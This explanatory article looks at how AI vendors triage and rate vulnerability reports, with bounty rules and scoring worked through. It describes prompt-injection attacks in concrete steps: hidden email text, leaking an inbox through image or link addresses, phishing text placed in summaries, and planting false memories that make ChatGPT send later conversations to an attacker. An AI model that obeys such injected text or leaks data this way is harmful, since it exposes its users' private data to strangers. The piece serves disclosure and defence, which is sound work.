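# Why AI vendors underrate vulnerability reports until shown a working exploit

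## How a report of an AI flaw is received and rated

AI vendors rely partly on outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Security researchers, academics and ordinary users test chatbots and coding assistants, and some report what they find to the vendor. Someone at the vendor, or at a firm it hires, then decides whether the report is true, whether it matters and who should act on it. Security staff call this step triage. It produces a severity rating, which usually determines how soon the flaw gets fixed and how much the reporter is paid. Some researchers complain that AI vendors rate flaws too low and respond seriously only to a complete and damaging demonstration.

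### Flaws, vulnerabilities and injected instructions

"Flaw" is the broadest term in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twelve reporting systems, applies it to any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. By this definition, a chatbot that insults its users has a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of another person's data. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy, written or implied. Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability therefore depends largely on which policies the vendor counts as security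 policies.

Much of the reporting on language model flaws concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce content it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats some text as instructions. The injection is direct if the user types that text, for instance to override the developer's settings, and indirect if the text arrives in a web page, an email or a file. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as send email, run code or browse the web.

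Vendors take reports through two kinds of programme. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports. A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out what people may test and how to report flaws. It doesn't pay them, but it often offers some legal protection.

### One report from submission to publication

In a hypothetical case, a researcher named Ines is testing an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. She writes an email containing a one-sentence instruction, in white text on a white background, to open the summary with the word "pineapple". She sends the email to a second account of her own and asks the assistant for a summary, which opens with "pineapple". Ines now has a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the flawed behaviour occurs. It shows that a stranger's email can steer the assistant, although nobody has lost anything.

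A working exploit would show how the same flaw leads to harm. Thacker describes one in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, using an email assistant as the example. The hidden text tells the assistant to add an image to its summary and to put the summary's text in the image's web address, which points to the attacker's server. When the victim's browser displays the summary, it tries to load the image, and that request sends the contents of the inbox, perhaps including a one-time login code, to the attacker's log. The victim only has to ask for a summary. If the assistant can send email or open web pages, the attacker can use those functions to get the data out instead.

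Suppose Ines stops at the pineapple and submits that. She has some reason to stop. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies, advises vendors to limit researchers to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm a vulnerability.

A researcher who finds a flaw must first work out where to report it. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others, and Google takes them through its own reward programme. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, for vulnerabilities and a separate form for harmful content. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know these routes existed or which one applied. Developers also told them that a useful report names the model, its version and how the researcher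 accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or somebody else's product), yet most forms collect only the model's name.

The next steps are easiest to follow at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, because its *HackerOne Process* is a complete public runbook. An AI laboratory may divide the work differently.

The platform triager, an analyst at HackerOne, opens the report, though software may process it first. HackerOne (2025) describes analysts who use its AI tool, Hai, to summarise reports, and expects Hai to take over many decisions to close invalid and duplicate ones. The triager checks scope, meaning whether the programme covers the product and the type of problem. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* puts this check before any judgement of credibility, since nobody needs to verify a report that would be out of scope even if true.

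Then the triager tries to reproduce the behaviour. CERT/CC advises analysts to begin by presuming that a report is credible, and to accept some wasted effort so that they don't reject good ones. Proof-of-concept code is only one of the signs it lists in a report's favour, alongside a specific account of what is affected and a description of an attack. A bug "with no discernible security impact" counts against the report. Ines's report explains the steps well but makes a weak case for the impact. The triager may well set it to "needs more info", which, according to HackerOne's *Report States*, is used to ask for a demonstration of impact as well as for help in reproducing the problem. If she has nothing to add, the report closes automatically after 30 days.

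A report that passes triage goes to the vendor's security team. At GitLab, the engineer on rotation usually trusts the triager's validation and decides whether the report is valid, how severe it is, and which label to close it with if it is invalid. The label can affect the reporter's reputation score on HackerOne.

| Closing label | Meaning on HackerOne | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the vulnerability | +7 |
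| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action; often the vendor accepts the risk | None |
| Duplicate | Someone reported it earlier, or the vendor already knew | +2 to −5, depending on the fate of the original |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible issue, and no demonstrated security implications | −5 |

"By design" is not in the table because it is a reason, not a HackerOne status. It means the vendor intends the behaviour, so there is nothing to fix. GitLab's engineers can close reports about intended features as "informative", a label that also covers risks the vendor knows about and has accepted. An outsider who sees only the label cannot tell the two apart.

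For severity, GitLab's engineers calculate a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that runs from 0 to 10. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the American government's vulnerability database, gives the bands for version 3: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The score adds a term for how easy the attack is to a term for what it damages. In version 3.1, where the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the terms are:

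Ease = 8.22 × (attack route) × (complexity) × (privileges) × (user interaction)

Damage = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each takes the value 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The score is rounded up to one decimal place, and it is zero if all three values are zero.

Ines's attack works over the internet, is simple, needs no account on the victim's side and requires the user to ask for a summary. Those four properties give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. An engineer who sees a stray "pineapple" as no loss at all scores the report 0.0. One who sees a stranger altering the user's summary as a low loss of integrity adds 1.41 and gets 4.3, which is medium. Had Ines sent the version that leaks the inbox, the engineer would probably also enter a high loss of confidentiality. The two losses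 together add 4.22, for a score of 7.1, which is high. The assistant's weakness is the same in all three calculations, and the scores differ only in the damage the engineer is willing to record. The formula also allows an engineer to work out the leak unprompted and enter it.

The current version of the standard, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, version 4.0, also lowers a vulnerability's score on confirmation that nobody has exploited it or published a proof of concept. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* preserves the older wording, which ran from exploits that are "entirely theoretical", through proofs of concept that need tuning by a skilled attacker, to functional code that works in most situations. The newer wording covers public code and known attacks, so an exploit that Ines sends to the vendor privately would not affect this part of the score, but it would raise the grade through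 the damage values.

GitLab's security engineer then opens an internal issue and alerts the product manager and engineering manager for the affected feature, who schedule the fix. If they will miss the deadline for that severity, they must ask for an exception. One security colleague approves the reward for a low or medium score, and two approve it for a high or critical score. GitLab normally publishes the issue 90 days after the patch. Most such vulnerabilities also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a standard reference number that lets the product's users look up the problem.

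GitLab also has written rules for correcting its first assessment of a report. If a later report reveals that the team wrongly closed a valid one as "informative", the team reopens the original and pays the later reporter for bringing it back to attention. If a later report shows that a known problem has a higher impact, its author receives the difference in payment between the two severities. So if somebody else sends in the image trick after GitLab has accepted the pineapple report, that person collects the larger part of the money. Because a better demonstration can raise the severity under these rules, reporters have a financial reason to build the exploit before writing in.

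### Where AI flaws depart from ordinary bugs

AI systems strain this procedure because their behaviour varies between runs. The same email may produce "pineapple" on one attempt and an ordinary summary on the next. GitLab reasonably prefers to involve a product team only after its security engineers have reproduced a problem, because without reliable steps nobody can find the cause or check the fix. But one failed attempt proves little when a flaw appears only some of the time. Variation can also lower the severity score. An engineer who treats it as a condition outside the attacker's control may rate attack complexity as high, which changes that value from 0.77 to 0.44 and lowers the inbox leak's score from 7.1 (high) to 5.9 (medium).

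There is also often no single line of code to correct. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, contrast traditional software, whose instructions people write, with AI systems, which run on probabilistic rules learned from data, and consider it an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model. Thacker recommends adding a standing instruction to ignore commands in emails, though he expects attackers to get around it. For the image leak, however, the vendor can require the user's approval before the program loads outside images, or allow images only from a short list of trusted sites. By Thacker's own estimate, in about 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model's output do, and the injection is only the means of delivery. This suggests a reason for low ratings other than bad faith: the pineapple report shows a product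 team only a property of the model, while the exploit shows them a component they can change. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI system that screens security logs for threats. If an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the system ignore a real threat, no other component is at fault.

Researchers disagree about how much this should change the handling of reports. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialised process. Piao and colleagues also set out the opposing view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. On that view, Ines's leak is clearly a vulnerability, but the pineapple is harder to judge because there is no outcome yet.

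### "Theoretical" flaws before AI

The suspicion that vendors wait for an exploit is much older than AI products. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Bruce Schneier recalls a time when researchers announced vulnerabilities without details, software companies called them "theoretical", and a patch followed quickly once a hacker had written an exploit. The best-known reminder of those disputes is the slogan of the Boston hacker group L0pht, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". For *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, Jericho (2017) asked former members where the slogan came from. One of them, Weld Pond, remembered that a Microsoft spokesperson had dismissed a vulnerability as theoretical and that an exploit then proved otherwise. He dated the slogan to about 1995 and said the year of the group's founding was added later. Nobody could confirm which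 vulnerability it was. *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out‘* (Fisher, 2018), an oral history of the group, describes a flaw in Internet Explorer 4 that was demonstrated in two ways. L0pht put up a web page that only locked up a visitor's processor, while Dildog, a hacker who later joined the group, published the exploit itself. Microsoft eventually wrote to offer a patch if the group would report such flaws before publishing them. All of this comes from the researchers' side, much of it from memory two decades later, so it is better evidence of a grievance than of how often vendors behaved this way.

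### The claim and what would count against it

The claim that AI vendors underrate vulnerability reports until they see a working exploit has two parts. Ratings must rise when a fuller exploit arrives even though the flaw hasn't changed, and the earlier rating must have been a mistake given what the vendor knew or could easily have checked. The mistake is harder to establish than the rise. If Ines's assistant could not load outside images, send email or open web pages, a low rating for her pineapple report might be right, and she would have no exploit to show because none was possible. But the vendor knows what its assistant can do with a line of hostile text, while Ines may have to guess.

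Evidence against the claim would include vendors promptly accepting bare proofs of concept and assigning severity ratings that later events confirm. It would also include vendors rejecting reports that contain working exploits, since something other than the quality of the proof, such as scope, must then be deciding the outcome. Published disputes can show that vendors underrate some reports, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers have more reason to write about a dispute than about a flaw the vendor fixed without argument.

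## What vendors' policies accept and what proof they ask for

Before sending a report, a researcher can check what the vendor has promised in writing. Piao and colleagues looked for a way to report vulnerabilities at 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. The companies include model providers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building AI. The team checked each company's website and its security.txt file (a standard place for a website's security contact), the big bounty platforms and search engines. They found a policy or at least a contact address at 168 companies and nothing at the other 96, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, though they expect other researchers would have the same trouble finding them.

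Of the 264 companies, 40% run a bug bounty, 16% run an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 companies offer only a contact address. Only 48 (18%) mention AI flaws. The team divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers first sorted the same random 100 passages separately to check that they understood the categories the same way. They scored 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, which accounts for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree on everything. One of them then sorted the rest.

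The team also compared archived versions of the policies up to August 2025 and found 205 changes concerning AI. Tripadvisor made the first in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project-management software, agreed to consider prompt injections in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. But about 70% of the mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024.

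Piao and colleagues class 46 of the companies as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Of the restrictive companies, 96 have no reporting channel at all, and only seven explicitly turn AI reports away. One of the seven, the digital bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary. The silent companies have a channel but do not mention AI there, though some act on AI reports anyway. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, although its policy does not mention AI.

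Nine companies in the proactive group, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite reports of AI issues and explain what they want. Another 29, including GitLab, add AI products or types of attack to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight mention AI issues only to send them to a separate channel that pays nothing. OpenAI was among these eight at the time of the study but has since opened a paid programme.

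### Which flaws count, and why others do not

The researchers counted 140 statements that put some type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are the counts for seven of the types:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
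| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and the rows cover different vendors, so the gap between nine out of ten and ten out of fourteen means little. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is harder to dismiss. Vendors accept flaws that they describe by the security rule broken, and they often exclude flaws that they describe by the technique or by the quality of what the model wrote. Ines's inbox leak, from the previous section, fits both the first row and the fourth. No vendor in the study excludes the flaw if she titles her report "attacker can read another user's email", but four do if she titles it "prompt injection in email summaries".

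Many public AI failures fall under the exclusions at the bottom of the table. The researchers examined 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample, taken from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them, and misinformation another 15%. These shares are probably too high, because the database relies heavily on press reports, which cover visible failures more often than quietly fixed security holes. Even so, only about 5% of the vendors accept reports of problems such as discrimination, toxic content and misinformation as vulnerabilities.

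Piao and colleagues also recorded the reasons that vendors give for leaving a flaw out:

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behaviour of the model | 7 | Skyscanner regards some issues as acceptable behaviour from a language model |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes what "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
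| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts some risk in exchange for usability |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI excluded issues that nobody can fix directly |

Vendors' written reasons partly support the claim that they underrate reports until shown a working exploit. An exploit directly addresses "no demonstrable impact" and may address "low risk". It does little against "not reproducible", which requires repeated trials, and nothing against "cannot be patched". It might not help against "expected behaviour" either, since a vendor that intends the assistant to follow links in emails can see an attacker profit from this and still call it a feature.

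Five of the nine most welcoming companies will reconsider an excluded type of AI flaw if the reporter demonstrates harm, and four will do so for a reproducible case or a strong proof of concept. The travel company Priceline pays for AI flaws that can "be exploited in a meaningful way". Under such a rule, better evidence brings an excluded flaw into scope, so a researcher who reads the policy carefully will build the exploit first. Vendors do not seem to value AI flaws less in general, though. Of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine pay more than for most ordinary vulnerabilities, and four pay less.

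### The rules at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft grades flaws in its AI systems by what they allow an attacker to do, and also considers how easy the attack is. A prompt injection is critical, the top grade, if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf with no interaction from the user. If the user has to do something, such as click once, the grade drops to important. Injections that only influence the model's output rank last. Microsoft gives harmful or false content no severity grade and decides only whether it is in scope for investigation. It does not consider the extraction of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, to be a vulnerability.

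The grade then determines the payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers Copilot, its AI assistant, as used with personal accounts. Prompt injection belongs to a category called inference manipulation, which pays as follows:

| Report quality | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Medium | $5,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $0 |
| Low | $2,000 | $1,250 | $250 | $0 |

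For a critical flaw, a well-prepared report therefore earns four times as much as a poor one. Microsoft also pays less for this category than for many others. A critical code injection earns up to $30,000, and Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a submission qualifies, so a researcher who can use a prompt injection to run code may be able to claim nearly four times as much. Moderate flaws have qualified only since February 2025.

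Microsoft's exclusions matter as much as its payouts. It does not normally pay for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions, or types of vulnerability for which it is already working on a broad defence. The last exclusion can rule out payment for a report even if it includes a working exploit.

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports from its general abuse programme to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which has eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The most serious, S1, covers what Google calls rogue actions. These are attacks that change the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", according to the definition quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. heise online's *Google* gives the example of an attacker who uses a doctored calendar entry to open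 somebody's smart shutters and switch the lights on and off.

Google's rewards depend on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top reward for a rogue action of $20,000 in flagship products, such as Search, the Gemini app and Gmail, and $15,000 in standard ones, such as the coding agent Jules. Reports of sensitive data leaks earn up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in Google's remaining AI products. McDade's (2025) *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* notes that less serious categories, such as phishing and model theft, earn up to $5,000. Bonuses for an unusually good or novel report can raise the maximum reward to $30,000.

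SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bug bounty excludes prompt injections, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend). But heise online lists prompt injections among the qualifying bugs if they are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. Both reports can be right if Google treats an injection by itself as a content problem, for which it has feedback buttons in the product, and pays for the damage an injection does. Thacker makes a similar distinction when he calls the injection a means of delivery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* notes that reporters must verify the problem themselves and demonstrate a clear threat within the programme's scope.

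Until then, Google's AI products were covered by its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set rewards using a grid of impact against probability. Rewards ranged from a mention in the hall of fame when both were low to as much as $13,337 when both were high. Impact included the number of users at risk. Probability fell if the attacker first had to guess a victim's identifier or get access to the victim's device. Google warned reporters that assessment could take more than a week, because its staff had to work out how a real attack would unfold and who would want to carry it out. It also preferred a short link to a proof of concept over a video explaining the consequences. Google's engineers therefore did much of the work of estimating harm from a proof of concept.

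OpenAI used to exclude model problems from its bug bounty, reasoning that they are not separate vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, alongside its existing security bounty, for risks that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers attacks in which a third party's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser agent, and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI did not specify how many attempts a reporter should make, which matters a good deal for flaws that work about half the time.

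For other potentially harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm". It may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they give a direct path to user harm and there are discrete steps for fixing them, so OpenAI still considers what it can repair, as it did before the new programme. Staff can move a report between the safety and security bounties, which should help reporters who cannot tell which one applies.

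In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme and directed reporters to its bounty on HackerOne. The bounty rules, dated 7 May, are the most explicit of the four about proof. Reporters must validate every vulnerability and supply "a working proof of concept". Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI or produced by automated scanners as "not applicable", which lowers the reporter's reputation score. It pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the issue. Reporters should send one vulnerability at a time, unless they need to chain several to demonstrate impact.

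Anthropic limits the bounty to its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, but reporters can send them to a separate email address. The rules do not mention prompt injection by name. They include two notes about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that leave little room for a better demonstration to change the outcome of a report. The first says that users can let the agent edit files without asking, and if other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not consider this a vulnerability. The second says that Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways around the agent's request for permission to run commands, but expects to close many of them as duplicates while it works on a general fix.

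All four companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks from these public programmes, but some pay well for specific kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000, more than the stated maximum at Microsoft or Google, for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must get past the company's filters and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also runs private campaigns, including on biological risks. Whether the main bounty excludes a type of flaw is therefore a poor guide to how much the company worries about it. Researchers can also submit to 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in other companies' models, which lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $100 for a system prompt.

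Several related programmes have changed since mid-2026, mostly because software now finds and reports bugs in bulk. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme, which is separate from its programme for AI products, after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In November, Anthropic shortened a deadline in its disclosure policy from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for others (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). That deadline applies to bugs Anthropic finds in other people's software, not to reports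 about Claude.

### One injection under the four programmes

Suppose that Ines's email assistant belongs in turn to each of the four companies and falls within the products that each programme covers. It now summarises every email as it arrives and fetches any images in the summary in advance. Her hidden text can exploit this in three ways:

- The summary opens with "pineapple".
- The summary ends with a link reading "see full message". The link's address contains the text of the inbox, which reaches Ines's server if the user clicks.
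- The summary includes an image with the same kind of address. The text of the inbox leaves as soon as the assistant fetches the image, and the user does nothing.

On the published rules, the likely results are these:

| Programme | Altered summary | Leak after one click | Leak with no click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Below important; $1,000 at most, possibly nothing | Important; $1,250 to $4,000 | Critical; $2,000 to $8,000 |
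| Google | Out of scope as a content issue | Data leak; up to $15,000 in a flagship product | The same |
| OpenAI | Out of scope, with no leak or harmful action | In scope if it works at least half the time | The same |
| Anthropic | Probably out of scope as a model response | In scope if Anthropic sees a flaw in its code | The same |

The Microsoft amounts are for inference manipulation. If Microsoft treated the leak as information disclosure, another category in the same bounty, the top payments would be $6,000 for an attack that needs a click and $12,000 for one that doesn't. Anthropic's row is the least certain, because the rules don't specify whether an injection that ends in a leak is a problem with the model's response or with the code that fetched the image. Ines would be better off writing her report about the code.

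The first leak makes a large difference in every row, while removing the click changes the result only at Microsoft. It can also be unclear whether an attack requires user interaction. In the original version of the example, the assistant loaded the image only after the user had asked for a summary. Microsoft's critical grade requires "no user interaction", with zero-click attacks as the example, and asking for a summary is arguably an interaction, even though it is what the product is for. For a high-quality report, the award differs by $4,000 depending on whether that request counts as an interaction.

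The first column depends heavily on Ines's choice of word. Researchers choose words like "pineapple" because they are harmless. The same hidden text could make the summary open with a fake warning from the user's bank and a fraudster's phone number. This takes no extra technical work and gives her an argument for plausible and material harm under OpenAI's rules. It might not help at Google, where, according to SecurityWeek, the phishing category covers code that an attacker plants persistently on Google-branded pages for other users to see. At Microsoft it would still count as influence over output. A triager at any of the four vendors could imagine this substitution on reading "pineapple", but one who doesn't may rate the report lower than the flaw deserves.

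Microsoft's two documents differ on this point. The severity table rates a flaw by what it "allows" an attacker to do, so an engineer who reads the pineapple report and knows that the assistant fetches images from any address could grade the flaw critical without more evidence from Ines. The bounty page, however, requires a report to "demonstrate a qualifying security impact". A bare proof of concept can therefore receive a high rating, but the reporter must prove the impact to be paid. Since the same report goes through both steps, the stricter bounty standard may well influence the rating, though the documents do not show whether it does.

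### Proving harm to other people without touching their data

Vendors want to see an effect on someone other than the attacker, but they forbid researchers to produce one on a real person. Microsoft does not normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker. Anthropic bars researchers from attacking accounts other than their own and from exploiting a vulnerability more than is reasonably needed to prove it exists. It also tells them not to access other people's data and not to keep any they come across by accident. Google told researchers in its abuse rules to "only ever target your own accounts". CISA and its partner agencies give vendors similar advice about minimal exploitation, which is sensible because a test can leak real data.

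Researchers who break these rules can lose legal protection as well as the reward. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it decides who has done so. Someone who reads a stranger's inbox to prove that it can be done may lose that protection. Piao and colleagues found a promise of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in only 18% of the others.

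Test accounts avoid most of the difficulty. Ines already sends her emails to a second account of her own, so she only has to put an invented login code in that account's inbox. If the code turns up in her server log, she has a working exploit and nobody has lost anything. Vendors encourage this to varying degrees. Microsoft explains how to set up a personal account for testing and asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the account name where possible, so that its staff can recognise security research. Anthropic requires researchers to use an email address issued by HackerOne for any account they create and to label each request.

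Test accounts are nearly enough to demonstrate an injection that arrives by email, since the assistant treats an invented inbox just as it would a real one. Other flaws are harder to demonstrate this way. If a chatbot occasionally shows one user a fragment of another user's conversation, the researcher cannot choose whose fragment appears, and with millions of users, one test account may never receive text from the other. The researcher is likely to see a stranger's private text first. Anthropic's rules allow for this by having the researcher report the accidental access and keep no copy. Test accounts also cannot show how many customers have a risky setting switched on or how often real people would click a malicious link. Google's old grid based rewards partly on the number of users at risk and the likelihood of an attack, which a vendor can estimate from usage records but an outsider can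 only guess.

A vendor could therefore reasonably ask for a demonstration between two test accounts before it pays, at least for flaws that researchers can reproduce that way. It has less excuse for rejecting a report for not showing the effect on real customers, since its own rules forbid testing on them.

### Written rules and actual decisions

Under all of these rules, the vendor makes the final decision. Microsoft may reject a submission at its "sole discretion", but may also consider each excluded case on its merits and pay above its published range. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a vulnerability exists. A Google panel sets rewards, and Google's older rules called the programme "experimental and discretionary". Two triagers could correctly follow the same policy and still disagree about the pineapple email.

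Vendors can also be more generous in practice than their policies, as Cursor's patch shows. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept AI reports under their general terms, and that a study of published documents misses private bounties and internal testing. Their counts cover only what companies commit to in public, not how many reports each company received, how it rated them or how often a second, fuller report changed the result.

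The vendors publish little that would fill the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws that all three companies paid researchers for but did not publicise. Researchers must often stay silent for a time too. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing until it gives written permission, and members of its jailbreak programme need permission even to discuss flaws the company has already fixed. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* states a looser policy, "we buy bugs, not silence", but researchers who want a reward must first give the company time to fix the problem. Accepted reports can therefore remain unpublished for months or permanently.

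## Cases where a fuller exploit changed the vendor's answer

Some researchers have published both a vendor's refusal of a report and its response to a stronger demonstration of the same flaw. The fullest record concerns ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user and uses them in later conversations. OpenAI began testing the feature in February 2024 and released it to the wider public that September, according to Futurism. Between those dates, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported memory attacks to OpenAI twice.

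### False memories in ChatGPT

Rehberger's May 2024 report showed that text from a stranger could alter a user's saved ChatGPT memories. He put a list of false statements into a Google document, and when he referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each of them. It then treated him as over 100 years old and living in the Matrix. Text in an uploaded image worked too. Rehberger adds in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that he could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

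The attack was harder to carry out through web pages. ChatGPT read the instructions on his test page but would not save anything, and he suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a defence. He found two ways around this, but neither was reliable. An attentive user could also have caught the attack, because ChatGPT displays a "Memory updated" notice that users can open to see what it has saved.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that false memories damage the integrity of the user's stored data and of every conversation that draws on it. This was an ordinary security argument, since CVSS counts loss of integrity.

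In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a complete exploit, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Someone using ChatGPT's Mac app asks it to look at a malicious web page. The page plants a memory that makes ChatGPT send the attacker everything the user types and everything ChatGPT replies, in that chat and all later ones. The messages leak through an invisible image, the same method as in Ines's inbox leak. OpenAI fixed the leak in a September release of the Mac app, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September.

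Both reports relied on planting a memory. The June report added the image leak, which Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address is safe to load, but the check protected the web version of ChatGPT and not the iPhone app. Rehberger warned about the gap in a blog post that month, and the Android and Mac apps then came out with the same gap. When OpenAI closed the May report, it had already received a report of each half of the June exploit. Closing the May report therefore looks more like a mistake than most refusals do, although the person who handled it may never have seen the older report.

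Using the same CVSS calculation as for Ines's email, a planted memory scores 4.3 if the loss of integrity is rated low, and the full exploit scores 7.1. But an engineer could have reasoned in May that a planted instruction affects every later conversation, and rated the loss of integrity high. The planted memory would then have scored 6.5 without any leak.

### What the fix left in place

OpenAI's September fix stopped attackers from stealing conversations through images, but web pages and documents could still write to a user's memory, as Rehberger pointed out when he published the exploit. OpenAI rated the reports by the outcomes they demonstrated, so it closed the leak but left the May finding, which it had already decided was not a security problem.

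Rehberger has also made an engineering argument for fixing the leak first. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), he writes that prompt injection has no deterministic fix and that outgoing communication is the only part of the chain where a vendor can realistically enforce limits. Ordinary code can block a request to an unknown server every time, while a model may or may not follow a hostile instruction. But a vendor could set a similar limit on memory. ChatGPT could ask for confirmation before it saves anything while an outside document is in the conversation. In May 2024, Rehberger had recommended giving users that choice.

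Other researchers soon exploited what the fix had left open. Tenable, a security company, found that an attacker could post a comment on a popular website that would plant or steal memories when a reader asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, the company first asked for a security contact in December 2024 and received an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published the advisory.

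Tenable's later research came even closer to the 2024 exploit. According to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*, the team planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak all its later responses through disguised Bing links, replacing the leak OpenAI had closed. OpenText Cybersecurity Community counts seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in total. OpenAI fixed some of the techniques, but others still worked, and GPT-5 was vulnerable to some of them. Tenable's advice to vendors was nonetheless close to OpenAI's approach in 2024. It expected no general solution to prompt injection soon and urged vendors to make sure safeguards such as the address check work properly.

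Memory attacks have also appeared outside research. Microsoft has observed numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants through links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Its examples of such links include ChatGPT's. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and these attacks relied on someone clicking a link rather than on a hostile document. But the attackers aimed to bias the assistant's advice, which doesn't require a data leak. The May 2024 report had already demonstrated that kind of lasting influence, and OpenAI declined to treat that part of the report as a security matter.

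### Refused and accepted reports at Microsoft

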